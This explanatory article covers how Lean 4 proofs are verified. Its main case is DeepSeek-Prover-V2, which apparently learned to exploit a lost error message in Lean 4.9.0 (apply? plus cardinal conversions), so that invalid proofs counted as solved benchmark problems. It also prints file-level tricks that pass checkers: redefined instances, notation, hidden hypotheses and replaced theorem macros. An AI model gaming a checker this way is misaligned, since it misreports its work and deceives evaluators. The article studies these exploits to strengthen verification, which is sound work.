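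The reported running times are hard to compare because they are measured differently. When Morrison proposed adding lean4checker to mathlib's continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that run on each proposed change, it added about six minutes of clock time to each run. That was in September 2023, when mathlib was smaller. The Kernel Arena counts the instructions that a checker executes on mathlib and converts them to time at a fixed 6 billion per second. The result is the same on any hardware but does not reflect time saved by running work in parallel. De Moura gives clock time on eight threads for con-leche, one of the newer kernels.

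| Source | Kernel | Time for mathlib | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison, September 2023 | official | about 6 minutes | clock time added to a CI run |
| Kernel Arena, current round | official, 4.35.0 | 33.7 minutes | calculated from instructions |
| Kernel Arena, current round | con-leche | 17.0 minutes | calculated from instructions |
| de Moura, October 2026 | con-leche | about 100 seconds | clock time, eight threads |

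The two figures for con-leche differ by a factor of ten, although the kernel and the library are much the same. Running on eight threads could account for most of that difference, so the official kernel's 33.7 minutes doesn't mean checking has become six times slower since 2023. That time is closer to what someone would wait for a single-threaded check of all mathlib, as with `--fresh`, although the Arena's checkers read an exported file instead of .olean files. The official kernel also needs 9.9 GB of memory.

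Checking a project that uses little of mathlib takes far less time. The Arena lists 66.9 seconds for `Init`, the core library that every ordinary Lean file imports, and just under two minutes for the standard library. Someone with thousands of proofs to check against the same version of mathlib can also replay the library once and then replay only each new file. The Language Reference refers to this approach when it mentions assuming that trusted libraries are correct. The approach is reasonable as long as the later checks load the same .olean files as the first.

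Even six minutes was long enough that Morrison considered running the check on a timer, or only on changed files and the files that depend on them. A few months later, mathlib's maintainers discussed running it on fewer commits. A delayed check suits a project with honest contributors, because somebody can repair an accidental failure the next day. But if a contributor is trying to cheat, the false theorem is already in the library when the check runs, and others may have built on it.

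### What someone relies on when a replay passes

lean4checker sends declarations to the same kernel that Lean uses. The README therefore says that it is "not an external verifier". If the kernel has a fault and a proof exploits it, the proof passes on the second occasion for the same reason as on the first. This was not a pressing worry in September 2023, when Böving confirmed that nobody knew of any holes in the kernel. By October 2026 de Moura was writing that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, the kernel included.

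The .olean files also have to be well formed. Lean loads them directly into memory without validating them, so, as Breitner pointed out in the first week, a deliberately corrupted file might attack the checker itself. In a harmless version of the problem, lean4checker rejects files from a computer that uses a different library for very large integers, so the README advises against relying on .olean files that somebody else compiled.

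Building a project runs its metaprograms, although lean4checker itself doesn't. Anne Baanen observed that a metaprogram could replace lean4checker with a program that prints "Looks good to me". Morrison found this a little silly, since a C program can replace a C compiler too. Carneiro had looked for a subtler attack, in which a project's files would run code inside lean4checker as it started up, and found none. Eric Wieser suggested keeping the checker where the build can't write to it, and Böving suggested copying the .olean files into a virtual machine and checking them there. According to the Language Reference, no further meaningful check is possible on a system that a malicious build has compromised.

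These risks are remote for an honest project. The ordinary gaps come from what a replay doesn't check. It accepts axioms, including `sorryAx`, as Sonny's test files showed. In 2023, Böving suggested that the checker could limit which axioms a project may use. In May 2025, Rute (2025) was still asking for official support for something similar, and mentioned Wieser's proposal for an option to allow only the three standard axioms.

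Up to Lean 4.28, according to the Language Reference, lean4checker couldn't check proofs that rely on compiled code, such as those by the tactic `decide +native`, because it had no access to the compiler. Since 4.29, each compiled computation used in a proof adds its own axiom asserting the result.

A replay also can't check whether the file proves the theorem the user wanted. It goes through the declarations in the .olean file and succeeds if the kernel accepts them all. If Lean never created the theorem, the kernel has nothing to reject, so even an empty file passes. A theorem that depends on a redefined `+` also passes. Kevin Buzzard wasn't very worried about altered notation, because the statement of a theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for a reader to inspect, whereas an unchecked declaration could be anywhere in a million lines. Wieser replied that the operation behind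 `+` depends on type-class instances, which could be hidden in the same million lines. Tracing the instances behind a statement can take thousands of lines of output.

### From a separate tool to `lake check`

For more than two years, users had to download lean4checker separately. Arthur Paulino had argued in its first week for building it into Lake, Lean's build tool, partly so that users wouldn't have to find a version that worked with their version of Lean. Morrison preferred a separate repository. By January 2026, Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed 58 versions of lean4checker.

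People can also fail to hear of the checker because it is a separate tool. In October 2024 a large group of volunteers was using Lean to work out which algebraic laws imply which others. Srinivas (2024), in *CI Lean Environment Check*, told the group that if they started using AI they should add the checker to their automatic tests. Terence Tao, who had started the project, replied that he wasn't familiar with the checker and asked what it did. He also mentioned that a major AI company had run its system on the project's problems and resolved slightly more than the 99.9% the volunteers had managed, with proofs too long to add to the project directly.

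Lean 4.28.0, released on 17 February 2026, included the checker under the name `leanchecker`, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026). Lean's developers then retired the separate repository. Its farewell notice, Reservoir's *Deprecated*, gives the new commands:

```
lake env leanchecker                          # the project's own files
lake env leanchecker Mathlib.Data.Nat.Basic   # one module
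lake env leanchecker --fresh Mathlib          # a module and all its imports
```

The notice describes the first command as a check of the project's .olean files, while the old README described it as also covering Lean and all dependencies. Anyone who wants to check the imports too should therefore use `--fresh`.

The `lake check` command in Lean 4.35.0 changes the checking procedure as well as the packaging. As de Moura describes it, the command first exports the project's declarations to a file in a documented format that other programs can read. `leanchecker` then checks the export with the official kernel, separated from the rest of Lean. Both steps run in a sandbox, which restricts what the project's code can do to the computer. Users must pass `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` to run the command without it. The sandbox addresses much of Baanen's concern, and Breitner had said that a defence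 against corrupted .olean files would require such an export format. Basic `lake check` still uses only one kernel, and it doesn't compare the project's theorems with a statement from somebody else.

Size is now the main practical difficulty. De Moura says the current approach to external checking won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines, and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The Arena's export of mathlib's 2.5 million lines takes up 5.9 GB. If checking time and export size grew in proportion to the number of lines, the official kernel would need about 11 hours in a single thread to check 50 million lines. A billion lines would take more than nine days and produce an export of over two terabytes. De Moura's team is working on a more compact binary format and on incremental checking, so that a change to one file wouldn't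 require checking the whole library again. lean4checker could already check incrementally in 2023, because each module has its own .olean file and a replay can begin wherever the last one ended.

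## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: a trained prover that learned to use a lost error message

A replay can check only the declarations that a file contains. In spring 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote proofs that compiled without a warning but produced no theorem to replay. Its developers counted those problems as solved.

The prover was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of April. It comes in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each has one mode that reasons at length before writing a proof and another that writes Lean code straight away. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, called this a huge improvement and asked for the proofs so he could validate them. By December 2025 another prover had solved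 637 of 672, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*.

### Thirteen extra problems

The PutnamBench results had one odd row:

| Model and mode | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no reasoning | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| 7B, reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 671B, no reasoning | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 671B, reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 |

On the four other benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, the small model did better with reasoning than without it, and worse than the large model in the same mode. On PutnamBench, the small model solved twice as many problems without reasoning as with it, and more than the large model did without reasoning. It solved 13 problems that the large model had never solved, which raised DeepSeek's total from 49 to 62.

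Ren and colleagues called this an unexpected finding and discussed it under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which were absent from the large model's output. (A cardinal is the size of a set, finite or infinite, and `toNat` turns a cardinal into a natural number.) They thought the technique helped with problems about finite sizes.

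An appendix prints two of these proofs. The first concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. If the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. The core of the proof is three lines:

```
a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b)   := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
    _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n         := by apply?
    _ = n                        := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
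```

The first and last lines convert numbers to cardinals and back. The middle line is the original problem in different notation, and its only justification is `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that might fit and prints suggestions. The proof never mentions that the rows are orthogonal. Without that assumption the statement is false, since a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s would give 4 ≤ 2. The second printed proof, about counting pairs of polynomials, restates the claim under several names, switches to cardinals and also calls `apply?`.

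Readers noticed within a day. In the chat thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Jingting said the small model was impressive to run, but pointed out that both printed proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through Kimina Lean Server, a system for checking many proofs in parallel, which marked it as relying on `sorry`. Auguste Poiroux then checked all of DeepSeek's published proofs for MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems, using Lean 4.9.0, as DeepSeek had, and found nothing wrong. Pietro Monticone had found a proof that used `apply?` in the validation half of MiniF2F. When Poiroux opened it in a newer version of Lean, the `sorry` warning appeared.

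InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, relaying the suspicion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" containing an implicit `sorry`.

### How Lean 4.9.0 lost the error

On 2 May Thomas Zhu reduced three of DeepSeek's invalid proofs to a few lines, as Zhu (2025) reported in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*. Morrison then simplified the example further, so that it no longer needed mathlib:

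```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?

example : False := f     -- error: unknown identifier 'f'
```

In Lean 4.9.0 the theorem produces no errors or warnings, only the suggestions from `apply?`, which Lean classes as information. The last line shows that the environment contains no theorem called `f`. Limperg's metaprogram, by contrast, had added a bad entry to the environment.

Zhu traced the silence through Lean's source code, and the fault needs both lines of the proof.

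The first, `have := Type _`, introduces a type without specifying its universe level. Lean arranges types in a hierarchy of numbered universes to prevent the paradoxes that arise when a type can contain itself. The underscore leaves the level for Lean to infer, but nothing in the proof determines it, so Lean creates a variable, `u_1`. A theorem can use such a variable only if it appears in the statement or the author has declared it, and the statement `False` has none. Lean should therefore report an "invalid occurrence of universe level". The detour through cardinals has the same effect, because every cardinal type also has a universe level, which converting a natural number to a cardinal and back leaves undetermined.

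The second line, `apply?`, finds no lemma that finishes the proof, so it fills the gap with `sorryAx`. A `sorryAx` is ordinary if a person wrote `sorry`, and synthetic if Lean inserted it after an error so that it could keep processing the file. Code that creates a synthetic `sorryAx` is supposed to report an error first, but `apply?` created one without doing so.

Lean then checks the universe levels, finds `u_1` and raises the error. The error message includes the proof, which contains a synthetic `sorryAx`. Lean hides such messages on the assumption that the user has already seen the original error, but here there was none. The hidden error still stops the elaborator before it calls `addDecl`, so the kernel never receives the theorem and Lean adds nothing to the environment. The usual warning about `sorry` doesn't appear either, because the code that issues it would also run later.

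Zhu confirmed the explanation by replacing `apply?` with `sorryAx False (synthetic := true)`, which also produces no error. Changing `true` to `false` brings the error back.

Each part of this makes sense alone. Hiding follow-on errors spares users a long list of errors from one mistake. Eric Wieser explained in Jiang's thread that filling the gap after `apply?` spares people an "unsolved goals" error on a goal they are still working on. Zhu thought `apply?` should stop filling the gap when no suggestion finishes the proof. Patrick Massot, a mathematician and Lean developer, did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents. Zhu replied that the change would help people too, and Rute agreed that a novice could waste a lot of time looking for a `sorry` that a tactic had inserted.

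Rute called the fault a soundness bug, but withdrew the term after Massot objected that it refers to the kernel. Because nobody could use `f` to prove anything else, Morrison classified the fault as a user interface bug, though "certainly a bad" one. That classification is right, but it doesn't help someone who counts accepted files. As Rute pointed out, a student could use the same trick to cheat on a Lean assignment.

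Current versions of Lean no longer had the fault. According to Zhu, a change in version 4.13.0 moved the universe check later and let the elaborator recover from the error, so that Lean adds the theorem and gives the warning. DeepSeek was still using version 4.9.0, from mid-2024, which it had also used to test its previous prover. But Zhu found a related case, in a definition marked `partial`, that still produced no message in the latest version. He reported it on 3 May, and Morrison announced a fix two days later.

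Carneiro argued in 2023 that nobody bypasses the kernel by accident, but DeepSeek's proofs contained no metaprogram of their own. Rute (2025) concluded in *A better Lean checker* that everyday tactics inside a proof can make a theorem vanish, and asked what would happen if the next such bug involved a powerful tactic such as `grind`. People might then mistake a strangely short proof for good automation.

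### Why lean4checker passed the file

Zhu ran the usual checks on his version of the example in Lean 4.9.0. The editor's counter showed no errors or warnings. `lake build --wfail`, which treats warnings as failures, succeeded. lean4checker also succeeded, because `f` wasn't in the .olean file. Running more kernels would not have helped, since they would all have checked the same file, which didn't contain the theorem.

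*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a list of recommendations to DeepSeek, describes the checks that would have worked. One was `#print axioms`, which would have reported an error that the theorem did not exist, rather than listing `sorryAx`. An automatic test therefore has to treat that error as a failure, because a script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would pass the proof.

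The other was an autograder that Rob Lewis had written for student assignments. It takes a reference file from the instructor and looks for each required theorem in the student's submission, so a missing theorem counts as a failure. Morrison and Lewis adapted it to the example and ran it in two versions of Lean. Together with the other checks, the results are:

| Check | Lean 4.9.0 | Lean 4.15.0 |
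|---|---|---|
| Build | no error or warning | reports the `sorry` |
| lean4checker | passes | passes |
| `#print axioms f` | no such theorem | lists `sorryAx` |
| Lewis's autograder | "Declaration not found in submission" | "Proof contains sorry" |

lean4checker passes the file both times, but for different reasons. In 4.9.0 there is no theorem for it to check, while in 4.15.0 there is one and the kernel accepts `sorryAx` as an axiom.

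DeepSeek had run none of these. According to Rute, Huajian Xin of the DeepSeek team said they had relied only on the REPL. Zhu pointed out that the REPL wasn't at fault, since Lean had given it no message to pass on. Morrison thought that anyone running an AI pipeline should confirm that the theorem is in the environment, because even a simple macro can make the `theorem` command do nothing. Rute answered that people would skip such checks unless Lean provided an easy official tool.

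Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one from MiniF2F and two from PutnamBench, and considered the small model's other cardinal proofs suspicious. DeepSeek has since corrected its account of the skill that reinforcement learning had supposedly discovered, which was a way of causing an error message to be lost. According to Vamshi and Yang's summary, the technical report says that the small model occasionally exploits a bug in Lean 4.9.0's interface, and that the characteristic sign is `apply?` combined with the cardinal lemmas.

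### The same model a year later

The model's weights are public, so other researchers still use it. For their August 2026 axiom audit, Vamshi and Yang ran it in Lean 4.15.0 on PutnamBench, which by then had 659 problems. They compared whole-proof sampling, in which the model writes independent, complete proofs, with a tree search that also proposes intermediate steps and concentrates on the promising ones.

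They first searched for the signs that DeepSeek had described, but did not treat them as conclusive. They judged each proof by its axiom report, whether or not it showed those signs. If a proof depended on `sorryAx` and contained a suspicious construction, they deleted the construction and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after | Share removed |
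|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With whole-proof sampling, four times as many attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was only one. More attempts give a model more chances to find either a proof or a gap in the checking, and on hard problems a gap may be easier to find.

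The audit also put Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a prover of similar size, ahead of DeepSeek's model. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 26 and 36 problems at the two budgets with the same tree search. DeepSeek's model was credited with 27 and 44 before the audit and was well behind afterwards. Vamshi and Yang found no `sorryAx` in any successful proof by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a third model, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, on any of the four benchmarks they used.

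Vamshi and Yang suggest that the search could multiply a behaviour the model already had, but they don't blame it for the extra invalid proofs. Such an effect is plausible because the search scores each intermediate step partly by the fraction of proof attempts that pass the checker. A step that leads to invalid but accepted proofs therefore gets a higher score, and the search spends more effort there. But the tree search also found more valid proofs, and at 128 attempts the audit rejected about the same share of its results as it did for plain sampling. Each PutnamBench figure also comes from a single run, so a difference of a few problems could be chance.

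The exploit never succeeded on two sets of physics problems. On one, the model wrote something resembling it for only 1 problem in 200, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suspect that the model doesn't know the physics libraries well enough to build the surrounding proof. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the similar attempts the model sometimes made on MiniF2F also failed, since it solves more than three quarters of the problems there.

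### Missing in 2025, present in 2026

The two accounts differ on what Lean did. In Zhu's and Morrison's examples, the theorem is missing from the environment, whereas in the 2026 audit it is present and depends on `sorryAx`. Vamshi and Yang nevertheless describe the behaviour in the audit as the same Lean 4.9.0 behaviour, persisting in 4.15.0.

Morrison's test with the autograder explains most of the difference. The same file gave "Declaration not found" in Lean 4.9.0 and "Proof contains sorry" in 4.15.0; the repair came in 4.13.0. When `apply?` fails, the repaired version should produce a theorem that depends on `sorryAx`, so the axiom reports in the audit don't show that the old fault survived.

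The example that Vamshi and Yang print supports this reading. It is a proof about towers of powers of 2, and it ends an induction step with a series of fallback tactics:

```
(try { simp_all [tetration, Nat.pow_succ, Nat.ModEq] <;> omega }) <;>
(try { apply? })
```

The proof concerns only natural numbers and contains no cardinals or `Type _`, so it has no undetermined universe level, which the 2025 fault required. By Zhu's explanation, the proof should have produced an ordinary `sorry` warning even in Lean 4.9.0.

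It is still unclear why the proof passed the first check in 2026. Vamshi and Yang describe that check as a scan for `sorry` in the source text. The word doesn't occur there, because `apply?` inserts the gap during elaboration. Most likely, Lean gave its warning and the evaluation didn't act on it. This would fit Dos Santos's 2025 result, in which the same server software marked one of DeepSeek's printed proofs as depending on `sorry`. Another fault may have suppressed the warning, but the audit gives no sign of one. Recompiling the 19 discarded proofs and keeping all of Lean's messages would settle the question.

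The proofs are invalid either way, and Vamshi and Yang were right to remove them, but the remedies differ. Upgrading Lean fixes a lost error message. It doesn't help a scan that checks only the source text, which will miss the `sorry` in any version.

### Did training reward the trick?

Zhu thought the model had found the bug through random generation on a very large scale and then exploited it. GasStationManager, a user who had written a proof checker for AI submissions, expected every model trained by reinforcement learning to do the same. Alternatively, the model may have picked up a habit of writing `apply?` when stuck, which training did little to encourage but never penalized.

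DeepSeek's method could reinforce invalid proofs in at least two places. The first was expert iteration. In each round, the current model attempts problems that earlier rounds failed to solve, and the proofs Lean accepts are added to the next model's training data. The remaining problems are the hard ones, where valid proofs are rarest, so any invalid proofs that Lean accepts would make up a larger share of the new data.

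The second was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model made 32 attempts at each theorem. If one proof passed because of a lost error message and the other 31 failed, that proof would have had an advantage of about +5.6. DeepSeek chose hard training problems that the model could already sometimes solve, so an invalid solution could have qualified a problem for training.

Ren and colleagues write that Lean verified the proofs during training, but they name a Lean version only for their experimental results. If training used the same checker as the evaluation, any invalid proof that passed while others failed would have been rewarded. It is uncertain how often this happened.

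The pattern suggests that it happened fairly often. Turning natural numbers into cardinals and back proves nothing about a matrix, and `apply?` by itself leaves a `sorry` that Lean reports. Combining them is useful mainly because of the bug, and the small model did so often enough for DeepSeek to notice. The large model did not, although its training data also included proofs from expert iteration. This suggests that the pattern became more common during the small model's own round of reinforcement learning, although the models' difference in size could also explain the result.

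Chris Bailey, who wrote a Lean checker in Rust, made the best counterargument. In the discussion that Rute started, he said the model hadn't learned to use this "guaranteed winning move everywhere". The trick doesn't depend on the mathematics, so it should work on almost any competition problem. Yet the small model solved only 23 of 658 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. A model that had thoroughly learned the trick would have scored close to 100%, and DeepSeek would surely have noticed. Rute made a similar point about cruder exploits. If a model discovered `debug.skipKernelTC` during training, it would soon use nothing else, and the developers would never release it.

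It seems most likely that training rewarded the trick in a limited number of cases and ended before the trick spread, which would make the two sides compatible. The 2026 results add little, because Vamshi and Yang tested a finished model, and the proof they print uses `apply?` without the cardinals. Such a proof should have produced a warning in Lean 4.9.0, so it is weak evidence that training had rewarded that form.

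Bailey also asked whether the trick had made the model worse or only inflated its scores. GasStationManager thought it had made the model worse, since the model now sometimes gives an invalid proof where a stricter checker could have taught it to find a valid one. Rute thought both were probably true, but nobody has measured how much worse the trick made the model, if at all.

DeepSeek could answer most of this from its records. If the company kept the proofs from training, it could recompile the accepted ones and count how many at each stage left no theorem in the environment. A count that rose during reinforcement learning would show that the reward had strengthened the behavior, and a low, steady count would suggest that the behavior came from elsewhere. A second training run on the same data, with a checker that requires the theorem to be present and free of `sorryAx`, would provide better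 evidence. If the cardinal trick appeared only in the original run, the faulty reward would be the cause.

Outsiders could run an easier test on the public weights by giving the model false statements to prove in Lean 4.9.0. Every accepted answer would be an exploit of some kind. Comparing the model's acceptance rate with that of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base-7B, the model it started from, would show how much of the habit came from DeepSeek's later training as a whole, but not which stage produced it.

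## Redefined instances and notation: valid proofs of altered statements

DeepSeek's invalid proofs in 2025 left no theorem behind, so looking for the theorem would have exposed them. On 7 May 2025, five days after Zhu traced the lost error message, Rute posted two lines that do produce a theorem, with a valid proof:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
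```

### What the kernel receives

`Add Nat` is the type of records that specify what `+` means on natural numbers. Each record has one field, a function that takes two natural numbers and returns one. `Nat.mul`, multiplication, is such a function, and the angle brackets wrap it in a record. (The chat archive has lost the brackets. Without them, Lean reports a type mismatch because a function isn't a record.) The word `instance` registers the record so the elaborator can find it, and `local` limits the registration to the current section or file.

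When the elaborator reaches the `+` in `foo`, it can choose between Lean's own record, `instAddNat`, and Rute's `instNatAdd`. At equal priority it tries the newest first, so it picks Rute's. With the numerals abbreviated, the two possible statements are:

```
-- the statement a reader expects
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 1 0) 0

-- the statement the kernel receives
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd) 1 0) 0
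```

They differ in one name, and the two names differ only in word order. The proof, `rfl`, works if both sides of the equation compute to the same value:

| Step | With `instAddNat` | With `instNatAdd` |
|---|---|---|
| Left side as written | `1 + 0` | `1 + 0` |
| After unfolding the record | `Nat.add 1 0` | `Nat.mul 1 0` |
| After computing | 1 | 0 |
| Right side | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel | rejects | accepts |

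The usual checks pass because everything in the file is valid. The build succeeds because the proof matches the elaborated statement. `#print axioms foo` lists no axioms because the calculation uses none. Replay sends `instNatAdd` to the kernel as an ordinary definition, then `foo` as an ordinary theorem, and starting from an empty environment makes no difference. Additional kernels would receive the same two terms, and a kernel that rejected them would be faulty, since 1 × 0 is 0.

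Sonny tested a similar file in which `+` adds one too many, so that 2 + 2 = 5. It passed the build, the axiom report, replay with and without `--fresh`, and nanoda, which reported 38 checked declarations, the same number as for the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 with ordinary addition. The command `#synth Add Nat` reveals the change by showing which record Lean finds for `+`. Another of Sonny's files proves 2 + 2 = 5 without redefining `+`. It states the equation in `Fin 1`, a type with a single member, where all numerals are equal.

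Rute's trick requires control over the text above the theorem. If a trusted party writes the statement and a model supplies only what follows the `:=`, the elaborator fixes the meaning of `+` before it processes the proof. But long proofs need helper lemmas and definitions, which come before the theorem, and a prover allowed to write those can also write an instance that changes what `+` means.

Lean can't simply forbid a second instance of a class for the same type, because large libraries often derive the same operation in several ways, and the elaborator has to be able to choose among them.

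### Changed notation, hidden hypotheses and redefined commands

The three-term notation from the Lean tutorial, which turns `1 + 2 + 3` into 1 + 2 − 3, works at an earlier stage. The parser applies it before the elaborator looks for any instance, so the kernel receives an ordinary subtraction. In its tutorial form the trick is easy to expose, because `#check`, which prints a theorem's statement, would show `1 + 2 - 3 = 0`. Lean creates a printing rule to match a notation only if the notation stands for a named function applied to its arguments. A more careful cheat can arrange that:

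```
def plus3 (a b c : Nat) : Nat := a + b - c
notation:65 a " + " b:66 " + " c:66 => plus3 a b c

theorem sum : 1 + 2 + 3 = 0 := rfl
```

The kernel receives `plus3 1 2 3 = 0`, which is true, but Lean prints it as `1 + 2 + 3 = 0`.

Rute also worried about `variable`, a command that declares assumptions for all the theorems below it. It saves mathematicians from repeating "let G be a group" hundreds of times. It can also do this:

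```
variable (h : False)
include h

theorem easy : 1 + 0 = 0 := h.elim
```

The theorem's real statement is that `False` implies 1 + 0 = 0, although `False` doesn't appear on the line that begins with `theorem`. `#check` shows the extra hypothesis.

A file can even replace the command that declares theorems:

```
macro (priority := high)
    "theorem " n:ident " : " _stmt:term " := " _proof:term : command =>
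  `(theorem $n:ident : True := trivial)

theorem bar : 1 + 0 = 0 := trivial
```

The macro reads the statement and the proof, discards both and declares a theorem called `bar` that asserts `True`. It applies to any later theorem of the form `name : statement := proof`. Its higher priority makes Lean prefer it to the built-in command.

| What the file changes | What the source shows | What the kernel checks | What `#check` prints |
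|---|---|---|---|
| The instance behind `+` | `1 + 0 = 0` | 1 × 0 = 0 | `1 + 0 = 0` |
| Notation, tutorial form | `1 + 2 + 3 = 0` | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 | `1 + 2 - 3 = 0` |
| Notation for a named function | `1 + 2 + 3 = 0` | `plus3 1 2 3 = 0` | `1 + 2 + 3 = 0` |
| Hypotheses, by `variable` | `1 + 0 = 0` | `False` implies 1 + 0 = 0 | the hypothesis and `1 + 0 = 0` |
| The command `theorem` | `1 + 0 = 0` | `True` | `True` |

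The last column is accurate only if `#check` works as usual, and a file can redefine it. A macro can also make `#print axioms` always print a reassuring sentence. Macros pass to every file that imports them unless their author marks them local, so running the command from a fresh file that imports the suspicious one doesn't help.

The solution is to collect axioms from the stored proofs with a separate program that never loads the file's macros. Carneiro considered the function behind `#print axioms` correct for any environment that the kernel would have built itself, and a replay establishes that the environment meets this condition. Without a replay, even a file not written to deceive could get a wrong report. Zhu described a bug in Lean 4.19.0 that made the function silently skip any declaration present in the front end's environment but missing from the kernel's. Lean's developers fixed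 it that May.

### Printing a theorem and reading it back

Logicians discussed this problem long before Lean existed. Pollack, in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), imagined receiving computer files said to contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and asked how one could come to believe the theorem. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, he separated the formal question of whether the files contain a derivation in a given logic, which a program can settle, from the informal question of whether the derived formula means what people say it means.

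Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Radboud University, named Pollack-inconsistency after Randy Pollack. A system's printing and parsing are not well behaved if it can print a theorem and then read the printed text back as a different statement. The system is Pollack-inconsistent if this lets it print theorems that appear to contradict each other, even though its logic is sound.

Wiedijk's *Stateless HOL* (2011) gives an example from his modified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, which lets users undo definitions. A user defines `X` as 0, keeps the resulting theorem, undoes the definition and defines `X` as 1. The system then prints two theorems, `X = 0` and `X = 1`. The two `X`s are different constants in the system, so 0 = 1 can't be derived from them, and only the printed text is contradictory. Wiedijk suggested that the printer could compare each constant with its current definition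 and print something like "obsolete theorem" if they differ. He also noted that unmodified HOL Light was already Pollack-inconsistent, which apparently nobody considered serious.

Hales notes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that some systems allow any string of characters as a variable name. If t in the true statement ∃n. t < n is replaced with a variable named `n<0 ∧ 0`, the system prints ∃n. n<0 ∧ 0 < n, which appears to assert that some number is both negative and positive. Mature systems still have milder versions of this problem. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that the 2025-2 release of Isabelle leaves out type annotations that a reader would need to recover the original term. For example, it prints the empty list of natural numbers as `[]`.

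Rute's `foo` fails the round trip outside its own file. In a second file that imports it, Lean still prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`, but the local instance no longer applies, so the same text, when typed there, refers to ordinary addition. A simple test is to add the line `example : 1 + 0 = 0 := foo` to the second file, which produces a type error.

The test works only because Rute wrote `local`. Without that word, Lean would also parse `+` as multiplication in the second file and would accept the printed theorem. A system that printed "true" for "false" and also read "true" as "false" would pass every such test. Checking for Pollack consistency therefore detects a mismatch between printing and parsing, but not an error that both share.

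Lean's default printer makes the mismatch easy to miss because it leaves out instance arguments. This affects honest users too. The documentation page *Lean.Meta.Check* explains that an error message could say a table has type `HashMap Nat Nat` when Lean expected `HashMap Nat Nat`, because the two types differ in a hidden instance. Lean avoids such messages by turning on `pp.explicit`, which prints the hidden arguments. A suspicious reader can turn it on too.

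A more robust approach is to print the theorem with a different program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* sets out a procedure for external checkers that ends with printing the declarations the user asks for, so the user can compare them with what they meant to export. The checker reads only exported terms and never loads the file's notation or macros, so the file can't change how it prints them. When Breitner raised notation abuse in Limperg's thread, de Moura replied that Gabriel Ebner's checker for Lean 3 had its own printer, and added that he had been making this point in his talks.

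Such a printer would show `plus3 1 2 3 = 0` and `bar : True`, which settles those two cases. For `foo`, a printer that abbreviates `HAdd.hAdd` to `+` and hides the instance would show `1 + 0 = 0` again. One that prints everything would show the long expression with `instNatAdd` in the middle, and the reader would have to notice the name and look up its definition.

*Future work and open issues*, a chapter of the same book, explains that mathematicians can't easily recognise their theorems in raw terms, but a checker that reproduced all of Lean's custom syntax would add a lot of code that users have to trust. The proof system Metamath Zero instead relies on a trusted parser, so that people can trust the text they wrote. This is difficult in Lean because any file can change the parser while it is being read.

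### How much a reader has to inspect

In Limperg's thread, Buzzard thought that inspecting the short statement was enough. Wieser, who warned that an altered instance could hide anywhere in a million lines and be laborious to trace, gave this example:

```
instance : Add Nat where add _ _ := 5
```

Every sum is now 5, so 2 + 2 = 5 has a one-word proof.

Buzzard's own example is a good test. Martin Dvořák wrote out Fermat's Last Theorem in the thread. With the variables renamed, his version is:

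```
theorem FLT {x y z k : Nat} (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z)
    (hk : 2 < k) : x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

Suppose the million lines contain Wieser's instance with 0 in place of 5. The statement then means that 0 ≠ zᵏ for positive z, which follows immediately because powers of positive numbers are positive. The statement still looks correct in both the source text and Lean's printed version, so a reader who takes the notation in its ordinary sense will not notice the change.

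Someone who knows Lean could inspect the statement properly in a few minutes, though. The reader has to look up the numerals and three operations, `<`, `^` and `+`. With `pp.explicit` on, Lean prints the name of the instance behind each one, and the reader can find the false addition by looking up one definition. The hardest of the three operations to check is `^`, because with mathlib imported Lean usually takes it from a general definition of powers in algebraic structures. Buzzard is right about a statement like this, provided that "inspect" means looking at the elaborated term with tools that the file can't alter.

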